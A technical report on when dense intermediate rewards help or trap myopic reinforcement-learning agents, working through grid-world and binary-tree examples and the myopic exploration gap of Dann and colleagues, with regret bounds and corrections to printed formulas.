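# When dense intermediate rewards help or hinder exploration by myopic reinforcement-learning agents, and how to measure the effect

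## Myopic exploration, sparse rewards and dense rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When the agent acts, its environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour actions that have led to high rewards. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari games and Go and to control robots, and they use the same methods to train language models.

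An agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better, so it has to explore by trying actions other than the one it currently rates highest. Most agents do this crudely, by adding random noise to their preferred behaviour. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent exploring this way may almost never reach it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. These sometimes make training succeed, but sometimes the agent collects them and never finds the large reward.

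### A grid world with nine squares

For example, suppose an agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and the goal is in the bottom right. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. Every attempt stops after four moves.

The *state* is the square on which the agent stands. Strictly, it also includes the number of moves left, since a square near the goal is worthless once time has run out. Each move is an *action*. One attempt is an *episode*, and its length, here four, is the *horizon* H. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, "go right to the wall, then down" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the four moves at random". The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode,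 here 0 or 1. Many tasks, though not this one, also use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

Two more quantities do most of the work in what follows. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows policy π. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action a and only then follows π. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, define the second in terms of the first, and without discounting their definition reads

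$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + V^\pi(s')\,\right],$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state.

For the policy that moves at random, both are easy to work out by hand. To reach the goal in four moves, the agent needs two moves right and two down, in any order. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences, 6 succeed, so the value of the starting square is 6/256, about 0.023. If the first move is to the right, 3 of the 64 possible continuations succeed, so the Q-value of "right" is 3/64, about 0.047. The Q-value of "up" is zero, because the three remaining moves are too few to reach the goal. An agent that knew these Q-values and always took the action with the highest one (the *greedy* policy) would reach the goal in four moves. But the agent starts without them and has to estimate them from the episodes it plays. As long as every episode has returned zero, every estimate is zero.

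### How agents add noise

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each state and action. After every step, it moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the highest estimate in the next state. DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this lets the method handle inputs such as images. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy itself. A network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples from these probabilities. Each update makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, while limiting how far the policy can move at once. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes PPO among the algorithms for training language models.

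Q-learning and DQN need a rule for sometimes departing from the greedy action. The most common is *ε-greedy*, which draws an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes the greedy action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5%. (The version in *Learning to Play* (2026) excludes the greedy action from the random draw, which changes these figures to 90% and 3.3%, but the difference seldom matters.) *Softmax*, or Boltzmann, exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, so the agent takes actions with higher estimates more often. If β is 10 and one action has an estimate of 0.8 while the other three have 0.5, the agent chooses that action 87% of the time. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the usual choice is *Gaussian noise*, where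 the agent adds a random error to its preferred action, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

All three rules use only the current estimates. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, call them *myopic exploration* and point out that the formulas include no measure of uncertainty. If two actions have the same estimate, the agent is equally likely to choose either, even if it has tried one twice and the other two million times.

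PPO is also myopic, although its noise is part of the policy itself. Its action probabilities reflect which actions have led to reward so far, but it doesn't count how often the agent has tried something or estimate how wrong the agent might be. If no action has ever led to a reward, the probabilities don't change systematically, and the agent keeps sampling much as it did at the beginning. Practitioners often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. The bonus keeps the noise from disappearing, but it doesn't direct the exploration toward anything in particular.

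*Strategic exploration* directs the agent's choices, unlike random exploration. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an N by N grid in which the agent drops one row per step and chooses between left and right. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. A chest in the far corner, N moves to the right, holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. The agent also has to learn which of its two actions means "right" in each square. An agent that picks at random opens the chest once in $2^N$ episodes on average. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise and heads right wherever it knows how. It therefore learns at least one more square of the diagonal in every episode, and the whole diagonal within N episodes. For N = 50, that is at most 50 episodes,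 against about 1.1 quadrillion for the random agent (the paper's figure, "over a quintillion", is too high by a factor of roughly 1,000). The paper calls ε-greedy and softmax exploration "dithering" and uses "myopic" differently from this report, to describe an agent that seeks information but looks only one step ahead.

Despite those numbers, people still use ε-greedy, mostly for practical reasons. Dann and colleagues note that with large neural networks, the strategic methods that come with guarantees require either solving hard non-convex optimization problems or using distributions that are hard to sample from, whereas ε-greedy takes one line of code and works well on many problems. This had not changed much by 2026, when Vernade and colleagues described exploration in deep reinforcement learning as a collection of heuristics and saw little work connecting them to the theory. Anyone designing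 a reward is therefore probably doing so for a myopic agent.

### The exponential worst case

Suppose there are A actions at each step, H steps in an episode, and exactly one sequence of actions that ends in a reward. An agent that chooses uniformly at random finds that sequence with probability $1/A^H$ in each episode, so it needs $A^H$ episodes on average to get its first reward. With A = 4 and H = 13, that is 67,108,864 episodes. Half of such agents would succeed within about 46.5 million episodes, but 37% would still have no reward after 67 million. At a thousand episodes a second, the first reward would take about 19 hours on average, or about 50 days if the task had three more steps.

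Learning cannot shorten this wait because the agent has not yet received a reward to learn from. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) notes that, in a similar example, ε-greedy and softmax agents both act uniformly at random until the first reward arrives.

An agent that has already settled on the wrong behaviour is worse off still. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes any particular non-greedy action with probability 0.025. If the greedy action is wrong at all 13 steps, the expected wait is $40^{13}$ episodes, or about 7 × 10²⁰. If it is wrong at only two of them, the wait is about 3,800. Myopic exploration is therefore quite good at finding improvements close to what the agent already does but has almost no chance of finding distant ones, which is why the placement of intermediate rewards matters so much.

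$A^H$ is a worst case, and many tasks need fewer episodes. In the nine-square grid, six sequences reach the goal, so a random agent needs about 43 episodes rather than 256. Spare time for detours usually helps too. Exponential growth is also manageable when the exponent is small. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) reports a short-horizon experiment in which choosing actions uniformly at random did slightly better than a purpose-built exploration method. In another environment, with two actions, the expected wait for the one informative sequence was only 128 episodes. ε-greedy eventually tries every action in every reachable state, which is enough for proofs that Q-learning converges, but this can take 10²⁰ episodes.

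### The rule of thumb and its origin

This led to the folklore that tasks with dense rewards, where a signal arrives at many steps, are easy for myopic exploration, and tasks with sparse rewards, where it arrives only rarely, are hard. Dann and colleagues state roughly this rule and credit the observation to Mataric's early work on robots, *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994). Laud and DeJong, in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), list Mataric beside Dorigo and Colombetti, who in 1993 used added rewards to pass a trainer's suggestions to a small mobile robot. Adding rewards to make a task faster to learn is called *reward shaping*.

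*Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) summarises a comparison of three reward schemes for robots that collected pucks and carried them home. Each robot had a handful of ready-made behaviours, such as wandering, homing and resting, and had to learn which to use given four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it was holding a puck. The first scheme rewarded only dropping a puck at home. The second rewarded several subgoals, such as picking up a puck. The third added "progress estimators", which, for example, rewarded a robot carrying a puck for getting nearer home and penalised it for moving away. After fifteen minutes, the robots with the single reward had learned at most a third of the correct policy, those with subgoal rewards at least half, and those with progress estimators at least two thirds.

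This is good evidence that frequent, relevant feedback helps a robot in a noisy world, but it is weaker evidence about myopic exploration than its reputation suggests. The comparison changed the algorithm along with the reward. The robots with the single reward used Q-learning, while the others added up the reward each behaviour had received. The robots in the richer schemes also chose an untried behaviour if one was left and otherwise the best so far, rather than exploring by random noise. A progress estimator could also cut short a behaviour that was making no progress, so some of the gain may have come from that interruption and not from the extra reward.

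A more basic problem with the rule is that density measures only how often a signal arrives, not what an agent can learn from it. If an agent receives 0.1 at every step whatever it does, in episodes of fixed length, the reward is as dense as it can be but ranks no action above any other. If the episode instead ends at the goal, the same reward can make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. With a horizon of 20 steps, an agent that reaches a goal worth 1 in four steps collects 1.4, while one that wanders until time runs out collects 2.

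The small costs in the grid with the chest also hinder exploration. They give the agent feedback at every step to the right along the diagonal, and all of it favours going left. With N = 10, an agent that ignored the costs and moved at random would open the chest about once in 1,024 episodes. Once an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has learned to prefer left at every square of the diagonal, it must move right ten times in a row against that preference, and the expected wait grows to about ten trillion episodes. Positive rewards can also mislead an agent, as in a grid world from Dann and colleagues where a trail of small rewards leads into the wrong corner.

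Laud and DeJong argued that learning speed depends on the quality of the feedback, which suffers when rewards vary at random or come long after the decision that earned them. In their view, learning speed depends on how many decisions an agent makes before it gets *accurate* feedback on the first of them, which is a better criterion than reward density. Ng, Harada and Russell had already worked out in 1999 which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but Laud and DeJong found that the question of which ones speed up or slow down learning had been "left largely unanalyzed".

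For somebody about to add intermediate rewards for a myopic agent, that question breaks up into several that a count of rewards per episode cannot settle:

- How many departures from its current behaviour separate the agent from the next reward it has not yet collected, and how often will its noise produce them?
- Once the agent has learned to collect the small rewards, is the goal closer to its usual behaviour than before, or further away?
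- Is the policy that earns most under the new rewards still the best one for the original task?
- How large can a small reward be, compared with the reward at the goal, before it starts to compete with it?
- If the return goes up during training, is the agent getting better at the task or only at collecting the additions?

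## Calculating whether small rewards help: the myopic exploration gap

To show when small rewards help a myopic agent, Dann and colleagues compare three versions of a grid world that differ only in their rewards. The agent has to walk from a start square to a goal square within H = 13 moves, which is just enough without a detour. Moves always have the intended effect, and the best policy in all three versions is to walk straight to the goal. The first version has a reward only at the goal. The second adds a small reward, called a *breadcrumb*, every B squares along the way. Each breadcrumb is worth 1/(2H), here 1/26 or about 0.038, and the agent receives it the first time it reaches the square. In the third version, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal into the bottom left corner.

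The paper caps the total reward in an episode at 1, and its formulas fit a goal worth ½, although the caption of its figure gives the goal a reward of 1. The calculations below use a goal worth ½, four actions, ε = 0.1 and B = 3, which places breadcrumbs after 3, 6, 9 and 12 moves. They also assume that only one sequence of 13 moves reaches the goal, as in a winding corridor. In an open grid with the goal seven squares to the right and six down, 1,716 sequences would reach it, which would cut a random agent's average wait from 67 million episodes to about 39,000.

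### What an ε-greedy agent learns in each version

The agent that Dann and colleagues analyse keeps all the data it has collected. Before each episode, it re-estimates its Q-values, working from the last move back to the first. In a grid without randomness, an agent that stores its Q-values in a table therefore has to reach a reward only once to raise its estimates for all the moves that led there. Ordinary Q-learning can need several visits, because each update carries the value back only one step. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the agent chooses at random between actions with equal estimates.

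With a reward only at the goal, the agent moves at random until it first succeeds, which takes 67 million episodes on average. *Langevin DQN* (2020) points out that the value of ε makes no difference at this stage, because a greedy choice among equal estimates is also random. After one success, the agent's estimate for each of the 13 moves is ½, and its greedy policy is optimal from the next episode on.

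With breadcrumbs on the way to the goal, the agent gets its first three moves right about once in 64 episodes. Its greedy policy then leads to the first breadcrumb. Beyond that square, all its estimates are still zero, so it moves at random again, but from a point three squares closer to the goal. It takes each greedy move with probability 0.925, so its chance of reaching the second breadcrumb in any episode is 0.925³/64, or one in 81. The chance is one in 102 for the third breadcrumb, one in 129 for the fourth, and one in 10 for the goal, which is only one move further on. An agent that wastes no moves therefore needs about 390 episodes.

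When the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal, the agent still learns to collect all four in about 376 episodes, earning 4/26, or 0.15, per episode. Up to this point, its return curve is the same as with helpful breadcrumbs. The chance that it has stumbled on the goal by then is less than one in 100,000. To reach the goal after that, the agent needs its noise to carry it off the trail and all the way there within one episode.

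*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) illustrates how unlikely this is. The researchers simulated ε-greedy agents in an open grid, with a greedy policy of walking straight down, and counted how many steps the agents took to first reach each square. Even with ε at 0.5, the agents hardly ever left a narrow band around the greedy route. Random actions often move the agent sideways, but the next greedy action moves it down again, and the chance of continuing sideways shrinks exponentially with distance.

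### The definition of the gap

The *myopic exploration gap*, written α, measures how easily an agent can discover that its current policy isn't the best one. Write f for the agent's current Q-estimates, $\pi^f$ for the greedy policy that follows from them, and expl(f) for the same policy with noise added, which is how the agent actually behaves during training. Let $\mu_h^{\pi}(x,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state x at step h and takes action a there. For a table of states and actions, Dann and colleagues define the gap as

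$$\alpha(f) = \sup_{\pi',\; c \ge 1} \; \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\left(V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi^f}\right)$$

subject to two conditions for every x, a and h:

$$\mu_h^{\pi'}(x,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\mathrm{expl}(f)}(x,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_h^{\pi^f}(x,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\mathrm{expl}(f)}(x,a).$$

The values V are taken at the start of an episode. The supremum can be treated here as the largest value that any choice of π′ and c can give.

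The bracketed term is the improvement, or how much more another policy π′ would earn than the current one. The policy π′ doesn't have to be optimal, since an agent can abandon a bad policy as soon as it finds a slightly better one.

The number c, which the paper calls the *myopic exploration radius*, accounts for how rarely the agent sees the relevant data. Suppose π′ always takes a certain action in a certain state, while the exploring agent gets there and takes that action in one episode out of 1,000. Then c must be at least 1,000. The state and action with the worst ratio determine c, so one very rare move makes c large even if the ten moves before it are easy to observe. The second condition covers the agent's current policy, because comparing the two policies requires data on both. This condition seldom matters for ε-greedy, because the agent often follows its own greedy policy. In the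 grid, the agent makes all 13 greedy moves in 36% of episodes, so the condition only requires c to be at least 2.8.

*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) connects these conditions to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. For a given c, the policies that meet the conditions are those the agent could evaluate accurately from the data it is already collecting. A large gap then means at least one of those policies is much better than the current one.

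The square root comes from statistics. When an agent compares two policies using noisy returns, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant episodes. If only one episode in c is relevant, the error is √c times as large as it would be if all of them were, which has the same effect as an improvement √c times smaller. Squaring and inverting the gap makes this easier to read:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2} = \frac{c}{(\text{improvement})^2}.$$

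Here c is roughly the number of episodes per relevant observation, and 1/(improvement)² is roughly the number of such observations the agent needs if rewards are noisy. Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes an agent spends on poor policies scales with 1/α², so 1/α² is the quantity to compare between reward designs, although it doesn't predict training time.

### The three grid worlds in numbers

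With a reward only at the goal, the policy that walks straight there is the only one that earns anything. The improvement is therefore ½ for every other policy. Now take the least favourable case, a greedy policy that prefers a wrong action at every one of the 13 squares along the way. Its noise produces each right move with probability ε/A and the whole sequence with probability $(\varepsilon/A)^H$, so $c = (A/\varepsilon)^H$ and

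$$\alpha = \frac12\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2}.$$

With ε/A = 1/40, this is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, and 1/α² is 4 × 40¹³, or about 2.7 × 10²¹. Xu and colleagues show that if a task has a single reward of 1, the gap is at most the square root of the chance that the exploring agent collects it. Here that chance is 40⁻¹³ and the goal is worth ½, so the bound is half the square root, which is also about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ and confirms the formula.

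The helpful breadcrumbs give the agent more policies to choose from. For an agent whose greedy policy is wrong at every square, the candidates for π′ include these:

| Policy π′ | Improvement | c | Improvement/√c |
|---|---|---|---|
| walks to the first breadcrumb | 0.038 | 40³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| walks to the second breadcrumb | 0.077 | 40⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| walks to the goal | 0.654 | 40¹³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

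The nearest breadcrumb wins easily, even though it is worth so little, because every further square divides the result by √40, or 6.3. An agent that already reaches the first breadcrumb is in much the same position relative to the second. Dann and colleagues conclude that any suboptimal policy could earn at least 1/(2H) more by changing at most B actions, and therefore

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2H}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{B/2}.$$

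For B = 3, 1/α² is therefore at most 676 × 64,000, or 4.3 × 10⁷. The figure without breadcrumbs is about 60 trillion times larger.

The formula slightly underestimates 1/α² because it counts only the three unlikely moves the agent needs to reach the next breadcrumb. The agent must also follow its greedy policy on the other ten moves, which happens with probability 0.925¹⁰, or 46%. Including this roughly doubles 1/α² to 9.4 × 10⁷. The error is small because ε is small. It would be serious for an agent with ε = 0.5, which takes ten greedy moves in a row in fewer than 1% of episodes.

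Breadcrumbs can also fail to widen the gap when the time limit is tight. Suppose the agent bumps into a wall on its first move, then follows the trail perfectly, collects all four breadcrumbs and ends the episode one square short of the goal. It can earn more only by setting off on time. Because the state includes the number of moves left, the agent's table has separate entries for reaching a square on time and reaching it one move late. If all its on-time entries favour wrong actions, it has to change 13 actions, not three, and its gap is as small as without breadcrumbs. The lower bound in the paper therefore doesn't hold for every policy when the horizon is this tight. In practice, such an agent should escape much sooner than that gap suggests, because it learns more about the on-time route whenever it sets off on time by accident. Still, a designer with a tight time limit should consider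 that breadcrumbs reward late arrivals as much as on-time ones.

With distracting breadcrumbs, the gap depends on how much of the trail the agent has learned. As long as it misses a breadcrumb, the gap has the same lower bound as with helpful ones. Once it collects them all, the paper gives

$$\alpha = \frac12\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2},$$

as if there were no breadcrumbs at all. The gap therefore falls from at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ over the same few hundred episodes in which the return rises from zero to 0.15. (The factor ½ is again approximate. An agent that gives up four breadcrumbs for the goal gains only 0.35, which puts 1/α² at 5.6 × 10²¹ and not 2.7 × 10²¹.) A large gap means that the agent will soon find a policy that earns more under the given rewards, whether or not that policy brings it closer to the goal.

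### How far apart the breadcrumbs can be

Setting the formula for helpful breadcrumbs equal to the one for a lone goal gives the spacing at which the breadcrumbs stop improving the guarantee:

$$B^* = H - \frac{2\ln H}{\ln(A/\varepsilon)}.$$

For H = 13 and A/ε = 40, B* is 11.6. With a single breadcrumb after 11 moves, 1/α² is at most 2.8 × 10²⁰, about a tenth of the value without a breadcrumb. With the breadcrumb after 12 moves, the formula gives 1.1 × 10²², which is worse than having none.

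Despite that last number, adding the breadcrumb cannot reduce the gap, because walking to the goal remains a candidate for π′, with an improvement of at least ½. At B*, the goal becomes the better candidate even though it is further away, and the breadcrumb is too small to add anything.

Even this is too pessimistic for a world without noise. The formula includes 1/(improvement)² because small improvements are hard to detect when returns are noisy, so a breadcrumb worth 1/26 contributes a factor of 676. The grid has no noise, so the agent needs to see the breadcrumb only once. An untrained agent takes 4¹² episodes, or 17 million, to find a breadcrumb 12 moves from the start, and then only about ten more episodes to find the goal. The breadcrumb therefore cuts the wait to a quarter, although it is useless according to the formula.

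The break-even point is therefore a poor guide to spacing. It is also nearly the whole length of the task, and with H = 100 it would be 97.5. In practice, it matters much more that each additional square between breadcrumbs multiplies 1/α² by 40. The value of 1/α² is about 27,000 at B = 1, 43 million at B = 3, 1.7 billion at B = 4, and nearly 3 trillion at B = 6. A designer who can run a billion episodes and uses 1/α² as a rough guide to the number needed would go no higher than B = 3.

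Intermediate goals can have the same effect without any added reward. Xu and colleagues consider a hallway in which N separate tasks have their goals one, two, three and more steps from the start. The agent explores each task with noisy versions of the policies it has learned for all of them. Once it has a policy that reaches the goal at step 12, that policy brings it within one random move of the goal at step 13. If ε is 1/(h + 1) at step h, the agent reaches the step-13 goal at least once in every 364 episodes that use the step-12 policy. An agent given only the 13-step task has to produce all 13 steps by chance. In both the hallway and the grid, the agent benefits from having something to learn within a few steps of what it can already do.

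### Goal reward and path reward in a binary tree

Dann and colleagues give a second example in which the agent can't waste time or take a detour. It starts at the root of a binary tree with H levels and goes left or right at each node, reaching a leaf after H − 1 choices. One leaf is the goal. Under the *goal reward*, the agent receives 1 at that leaf and nothing elsewhere. Under the *path reward*, it receives 1/H for each step along the path to the goal.

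With the goal reward, an agent whose greedy policy is wrong at every node on the path needs H − 1 random choices to come out right. Each does so with probability ε/2, and the gap is

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{(H-1)/2}.$$

(The paper prints c as $(\varepsilon/2)^{H-1}$, but c is at least 1, so it must be the inverse.) With the path reward, π′ only has to stay on the path for one step longer than the current policy. That takes one random choice and earns 1/H, so

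$$\alpha = \frac{1}{H}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

For H = 13 and ε = 0.1, 1/α² is about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ under the goal reward and 3,380 under the path reward, or about 6,000 if one includes the chance of following the greedy policy at the other nodes. It grows exponentially with H under the goal reward but only with H² under the path reward. Doubling the tree's depth would therefore raise the goal-reward figure to about 3 × 10³² and multiply the path-reward figure by four.

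The path reward is the most favourable kind of dense reward. The agent receives a reward at every correct step and none anywhere else, and a wrong turn ends the rewards for good. To specify them, the designer must already know the right action at every node on the path, and could often use that knowledge to program the solution directly. The example is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much dense rewards can help exploration than as a method for designing them.

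### A trapped agent compared with an untrained one

Dann and colleagues base their guarantee on the gap's smallest value over all the poor policies the agent might have. By that measure, the grid with distracting breadcrumbs is about as hard as the grid with none, at roughly 10²¹ in both cases. But for an agent that starts without any preferences, distracting breadcrumbs can be far worse than none.

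The policy with the smallest gap is a greedy policy that is wrong at all 13 squares. An agent that has never received a reward instead breaks ties at random, so it finds the goal with probability $A^{-H}$ per episode. By the definition, this gives c = 4¹³ and 1/α² = 2.7 × 10⁸, which is smaller than the worst case by a factor of 10¹³. So the gap of an individual policy does reflect the difference, which is lost only when one takes the minimum over all policies.

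Suppose the agent has learned the distracting trail, the path to the goal separates from that trail at the first step, and the agent prefers some other action at every square on the path to the goal. Its chance of finding the goal is then $(\varepsilon/A)^H$, or once in 6.7 × 10²⁰ episodes. The wait is longer than before by a factor of $(1/\varepsilon)^H$, which is 10¹³ here. At a thousand episodes a second, the agent would need 21 billion years to find the goal.

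The assumption that the agent prefers another action at each square often fails. It fails, for example, if the trail and the way to the goal are two corridors that meet only at the start. After five moves towards the goal, the agent has eight left, just enough to walk back and collect the first breadcrumb. After six moves, it's too late. Even an agent that has learned to turn back whenever it can still reach a breadcrumb has no reason to prefer any action over the last seven moves, so it chooses them at random. Its chance of reaching the goal is then (1/40)⁶ × (1/4)⁷, or one in 6.7 × 10¹³ episodes. That is still a million times lower than with no breadcrumbs, and success would take over 2,000 years at the same speed, but the chance is much higher than the full formula gives.

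The full formula applies when a distraction is available at every step. Dann and colleagues construct such a case. To stay on the good chain, the agent has to take one particular action at each of h steps, and only the last step gives a reward, which is 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. Any other action moves the agent permanently to a second chain, which gives 1/(8h) at every step until step h. An agent that leaves at once collects 1/8 in total, a third of the good chain's average reward. But if the agent's only early sample of the final reward was a zero, it prefers leaving at every step, and it waits about $(A/\varepsilon)^h$ episodes for another sample. With h = 13, each of the rewards that draw it away is smaller than 0.01.

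Making these rewards smaller makes no difference to an ε-greedy agent, because its choice depends only on which action has the highest estimate. A softmax agent's choice also depends on how far apart the estimates are. Suppose β is 10 and the distracting action's estimate is 4/26 higher than those of the three other actions at each of the 13 steps. The softmax agent then finds the goal about once in 3 × 10¹¹ episodes. If the difference is a hundred times smaller, it finds the goal about once in 70 million episodes, almost as often as an untrained agent, while the ε-greedy agent still finds it only once in 6.7 × 10²⁰. The same distinction applies to the grid with the chest, for which Osband and colleagues give a learning time of the order of $2^N$ for agents that add random noise. That is about right for softmax, because the penalties are tiny, but far too low for an ε-greedy agent that has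 learned to avoid them.

If the trapped agent prefers a wrong action at every square, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens its wait from 6.7 × 10²⁰ to 5.5 × 10¹¹ episodes, which is still about 8,000 times as long as the untrained agent's. It also makes the agent perform much worse in the meantime. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) examines this trade-off for an agent with a fixed exploration rate that can keep its current reward or look for a larger one at a distance. The rate that earns the most rises with the distance up to a critical point, then drops abruptly to zero. Dabney and colleagues keep ε-greedy but let the agent repeat each random action for a random number of steps, which makes long excursions much more likely. That should help most if the route to the goal has long straight stretches, and less in a winding corridor.

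The untrained agent's advantage also depends on how the programmer handles ties. When several estimates are equal, some code takes the first action listed. If that action is "up" and the way to the goal never goes up, the agent prefers the wrong action at all 13 squares before it has learned anything, and it takes as long to reach the goal as the fully trapped agent. Xu and colleagues use a similar agent, which always moves left in a hallway with the goal on the right, to show how small the gap can get. In the binary tree with the goal reward, random tie-breaking finds the right leaf once in 4,096 episodes, whereas a policy that is wrong at every node needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes. It is therefore worth checking that the untrained agent chooses at random before adding breadcrumbs to a task without intermediate rewards.

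## What the gap guarantees and where it misleads

Dann and colleagues use the gap to limit how many episodes an agent can waste on poor policies. Take any set of Q-estimates whose greedy policies are all suboptimal, and let α be the smallest gap in the set. With high probability, the number n of episodes in which the agent relies on estimates from that set satisfies

$$n \le \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^2 d}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

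The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and d measures how complicated the learning problem is. The theorem applies to the agent from the grid worlds and assumes that the agent can represent both the true Q-function and the result of backing up any of its estimates by one step. This assumption always holds for a table but may not hold for a neural network.

The number d is the *Bellman-Eluder dimension*. An estimate's *Bellman error* is the difference between the estimated value of an action and the expected reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose the agent tries a series of policies, and for each new policy, some estimate has almost no Bellman error under the earlier policies but a substantial error under the new one. The longest possible series of this kind has length d, so d is roughly the number of times new data can reveal errors that earlier data didn't. If the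 agent stores Q-values in a table with S states and A actions, d is at most S × A. If it calculates them as a weighted sum of a few features, d is about the number of features.

In the grid with helpful breadcrumbs three squares apart, 1/α² was at most 4.3 × 10⁷. If the corridor has 14 squares, d is at most 56 (ignoring the record of which breadcrumbs the agent has collected). The limit is then about 4 × 10¹¹ episodes, about a billion times the 390 or so that an untrained agent needs. The hidden factors make the limit larger still. One of them, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable value functions, is roughly proportional to S × A for a table.

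### Why the gap appears squared

The proof compares two estimates of how much return the agent misses:

1. Sort the poor Q-estimates into groups with roughly the same exploration radius c, and consider the n episodes that belong to one group.
2. By the definition of the gap, some policy π′ would earn at least α√c more than the greedy policy in each of these episodes. The missed return therefore adds up to at least nα√c.
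3. If the agent's estimates favour the greedy policy although π′ is better, they must be wrong somewhere. The missed return in one episode is at most the sum of the Bellman errors along the two policies, over all H steps.
4. The agent fits its estimates to past data by least squares, so their squared errors on that data are small in total. The data come from the noisy policy, but the two conditions in the definition of the gap ensure that the total under π′ or the greedy policy is at most c times as large.
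5. Estimates that fit all the past data can be badly wrong about the next policy only about d times. This limits the total missed return to about H√(cdn).

Combining steps 2 and 5 gives nα√c ≤ H√(cdn). The radius cancels, which leaves n ≤ H²d/α².

A better proof could not remove the 1/α² in general. Dann and colleagues show this with many copies of their two-chain task, in which one unlucky sample can trap the agent. The agent starts each episode in a random copy, and what it learns in one copy doesn't help in the others. With S states in total, it needs on the order of S/α² episodes on average to come within 1/16 of the best return. They build such tasks for gaps down to about $(\varepsilon/A)^{H/2}$, although the paper prints the two ends of the range of gaps in the wrong order.

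This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on α, but it lacks the factor H² and grows more slowly with the size of the table. It also applies to specially built tasks with a random reward. Other tasks with the same gap can be much easier, as the noise-free grid shows.

### What the guarantee implies for ε

To weigh the faster discoveries of a larger ε against its extra mistakes, Dann and colleagues use *regret*, the total amount by which the agent's returns fall short of the best policy's. For N episodes in the grid with helpful breadcrumbs, they obtain

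$$\mathrm{Reg}(N) \le \varepsilon H N + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{S A^{B+1} H^4}{\varepsilon^B}\right).$$

The first term is the cost of the noise, and the second comes from the episodes with a poor greedy policy. (The second term relies on the paper's lower bound for the gap, which requires some slack in the time limit.) The two terms balance at

$$\varepsilon \approx A\left(\frac{S H^3}{N}\right)^{1/(B+1)}.$$

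The best ε therefore falls as the number of planned episodes rises, and it falls faster when the breadcrumbs are closer together. It halves when the number of episodes grows 4-fold at B = 1 (a breadcrumb on every square) and 16-fold at B = 3. For the 14-square corridor, the formula gives ε = 0.1 for about 49 million episodes at B = 1 and about 79 billion at B = 3.

These figures are too rough to use as settings. Rewards add up to at most 1 per episode, so regret cannot exceed N, and at B = 3 the bound drops below N only after 3.6 trillion episodes. The analysis also assumes a fixed ε, whereas many practitioners reduce it during training. The formula is still a reason not to copy ε from a task with closely spaced rewards to one with more widely spaced rewards.

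The same calculation works for other tasks if we know h, the number of unlikely actions that separate a poor policy from a better one. Regret then grows at most like $N^{(h+1)/(h+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret takes eight times as many episodes when h is 1 and 32,768 times as many when h is 13.

### When the dynamics make exploration easy

Some tasks are easy to explore whatever their rewards, because the agent's random actions take it almost everywhere. An ε-greedy agent takes every action with probability at least ε/A, so the exploration radius is at most $(A/\varepsilon)^H$. (Corollary 1 of the paper prints the inverse, $(\varepsilon/A)^H$, which is impossible because the radius is at least 1. The proof gives the correct bound.) Dann and colleagues identify two properties of a task that keep the radius much smaller than this bound.

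The first is a short *covering length*, the number of episodes L after which the agent has taken every action in every state with probability at least one half. If L is small, no reward can go undiscovered for long, and 1/α² is at most about L divided by the square of the policy's shortfall. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a formula for estimating L. If there are 100 combinations of state and action, and each has at least a one in 1,000 chance of occurring at some particular step of an episode, then L is at most 5,300 episodes.

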